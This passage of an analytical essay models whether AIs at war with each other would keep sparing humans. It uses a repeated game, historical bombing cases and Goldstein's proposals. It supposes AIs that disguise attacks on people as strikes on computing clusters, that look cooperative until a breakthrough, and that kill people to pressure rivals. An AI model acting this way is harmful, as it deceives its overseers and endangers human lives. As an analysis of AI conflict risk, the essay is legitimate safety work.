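Blurred lines also make it easier to disguise an attack on people as an attack on a lawful target. American bombers over Germany put about half their effort into bombing by radar, which officers knew was as indiscriminate as Britain's raids on whole cities. The official targets were often rail yards, but a large share of the bombs were incendiaries, which were ineffective against rail yards and good at burning houses. An AI could likewise announce that it was attacking a computing cluster and choose a weapon that mainly killed people living nearby.

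In the bystander game, this raises a, because striking near people brings a military gain, and lowers v, because the rival may not recognise the breach. If a rises from 2 to 3 and the rival recognises only half of the breaches, the required δ rises from 0.6 to about 0.85.

Goldstein favours clearly separating civilian and military AIs. This would be hard to verify, since a model that schedules surgery in a hospital one day could direct drones the next, and copying it to a military system might take minutes. Separate power lines and data centres far from cities would be easier to inspect. Moving them would take years, though, and an AI might prefer to keep its computers in a city if its rival had any reason to spare the people there.

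Szilard's price lists could also be used between AIs. B would announce in advance which of A's computing clusters it would destroy if A destroyed a given city. A would then know what it would lose by attacking a city, and both would know when B had retaliated enough. The list would also give an AI indifferent to humans a reason to care what happened to the city.

The penalty would have to be large enough to deter A, and B would have to be willing to impose it. Suppose A has no stake in people, k is 0.2, a is 2 and δ is 0.8. A must then lose at least 0.2 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.6, for each round in which it disregards people. If A becomes desperate and a rises to 6, the penalty must be at least 1.4. A list of penalties drawn up in peacetime could therefore be too lenient once A is desperate, and A might accept the penalty and disregard people anyway. B would also have to risk a further attack to avenge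 people it may not value. If B does value them, A can learn from the list which cities to threaten.

### When one of many AIs has no stake

Adding more AIs makes it less likely that all of them have a reason to spare people. Suppose each AI independently has a 10% chance of having no such reason. The chance that all of them have one is then 81% with two AIs, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

A single AI that is indifferent to people doesn't have to end the rule of sparing them. If it is weak, the others can keep following the rule and punish it together. But each would prefer to let the others do the fighting, and the indifferent AI grows stronger while they wait. If disregarding people lets it grow 10% faster per round than the rest, it will nearly double in size relative to them within seven rounds. By then, punishing it could be much harder, and an AI that has spared people until now may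 decide that continuing to do so is too dangerous.

Extra parties also make it harder to know whom to punish. With two AIs, each knows that a deliberate breach it didn't commit was its rival's work, but with five, an innocent AI has four suspects. It could drop the rule, which punishes the innocent AIs as well as the guilty one and leaves people without protection. If it instead attacks one of the four at random, the guilty AI has only a 25% chance of being hit. An AI might also stage a massacre to make two of its rivals fight each other.

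Some of Goldstein's proposals for preventing a war between AIs and humans have mixed effects here. He suggests building AIs with many different architectures, so that they think differently and struggle to coordinate against people. The same differences would make it harder for them to find a shared rule about sparing people. He also suggests giving each AI a strong national identity within a human state. An AI that identified with France would have a stake in protecting the French, but that would give its enemies a reason to threaten them, and people elsewhere would gain nothing.

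### Erosion and sudden collapse

Restraint can erode over many rounds or collapse in a single one. In *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, a review of two books, Kinsella (2008) considers Downes's evidence on change over time one of his most important contributions. Downes found that governments tend to treat civilians worse as a war goes on. They also tend to describe the enemy as barbarous after the fighting has become severe, to justify harsher measures they already want to take. If AIs followed the same pattern, their conduct in the first weeks of a war would be a poor guide to how they would act later.

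Rising costs, unnoticed breaches and blurred targets would mostly erode restraint gradually. Each strike lands a little closer to a town than the last, and neither side sees any single strike as a breach that requires a response. Restraint is more likely to collapse suddenly because of a breakthrough, a known end date or a chance to win outright. This could happen without warning, because an AI that expects one of these has good reason to look cooperative until it acts.

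Erosion can also lead to collapse, because the bystander game has a threshold. Suppose both AIs have a δ of 0.8, and conditions worsen moderately in three ways.

| Change from the original numbers | Required δ | Would AIs with a δ of 0.8 spare people? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | Yes |
| The cost of sparing (k) rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes |
| The advantage (a) rises from 2 to 3 | 0.73 | Yes |
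| The rival notices only half of all breaches | 0.75 | Yes |
| All three at once | 0.89 | No |

Outside observers would see little change in the AIs' behavior after the first or second of these, so they could mistake a rule close to failing for a secure one.

Some of these conditions are likely to arrive together because they have the same cause. If one AI makes a sudden advance, it gains a chance to win quickly, and its rivals become desperate to act first. Both effects raise a, and the chance that the war will soon end lowers δ. Faster industry also increases what an AI gives up for each month it spends working around people. A rapid shift in power therefore looks like the most dangerous event for a norm of sparing humans, and Goldstein's reasons for expecting such shifts apply to any AIs that are still improving.

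This could be worse early in a war between AIs. Many of their computers would probably still be in or near cities and use the same power grid as everyone else, so people would be hardest to separate from targets. The AIs would also know least about one another's abilities and would have had little time to learn which incidents were accidents. But they would still need human engineers, which would give them some reason to spare at least those people.

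A later war might be fought mainly between automated factories on separate sites, with better monitoring and fewer accidents. The main danger would then come from k. AIs that no longer needed people could want the land under human farms and cities for their own industry. If they valued that land more than human survival, the rule would fail even with perfect monitoring and endless patience.
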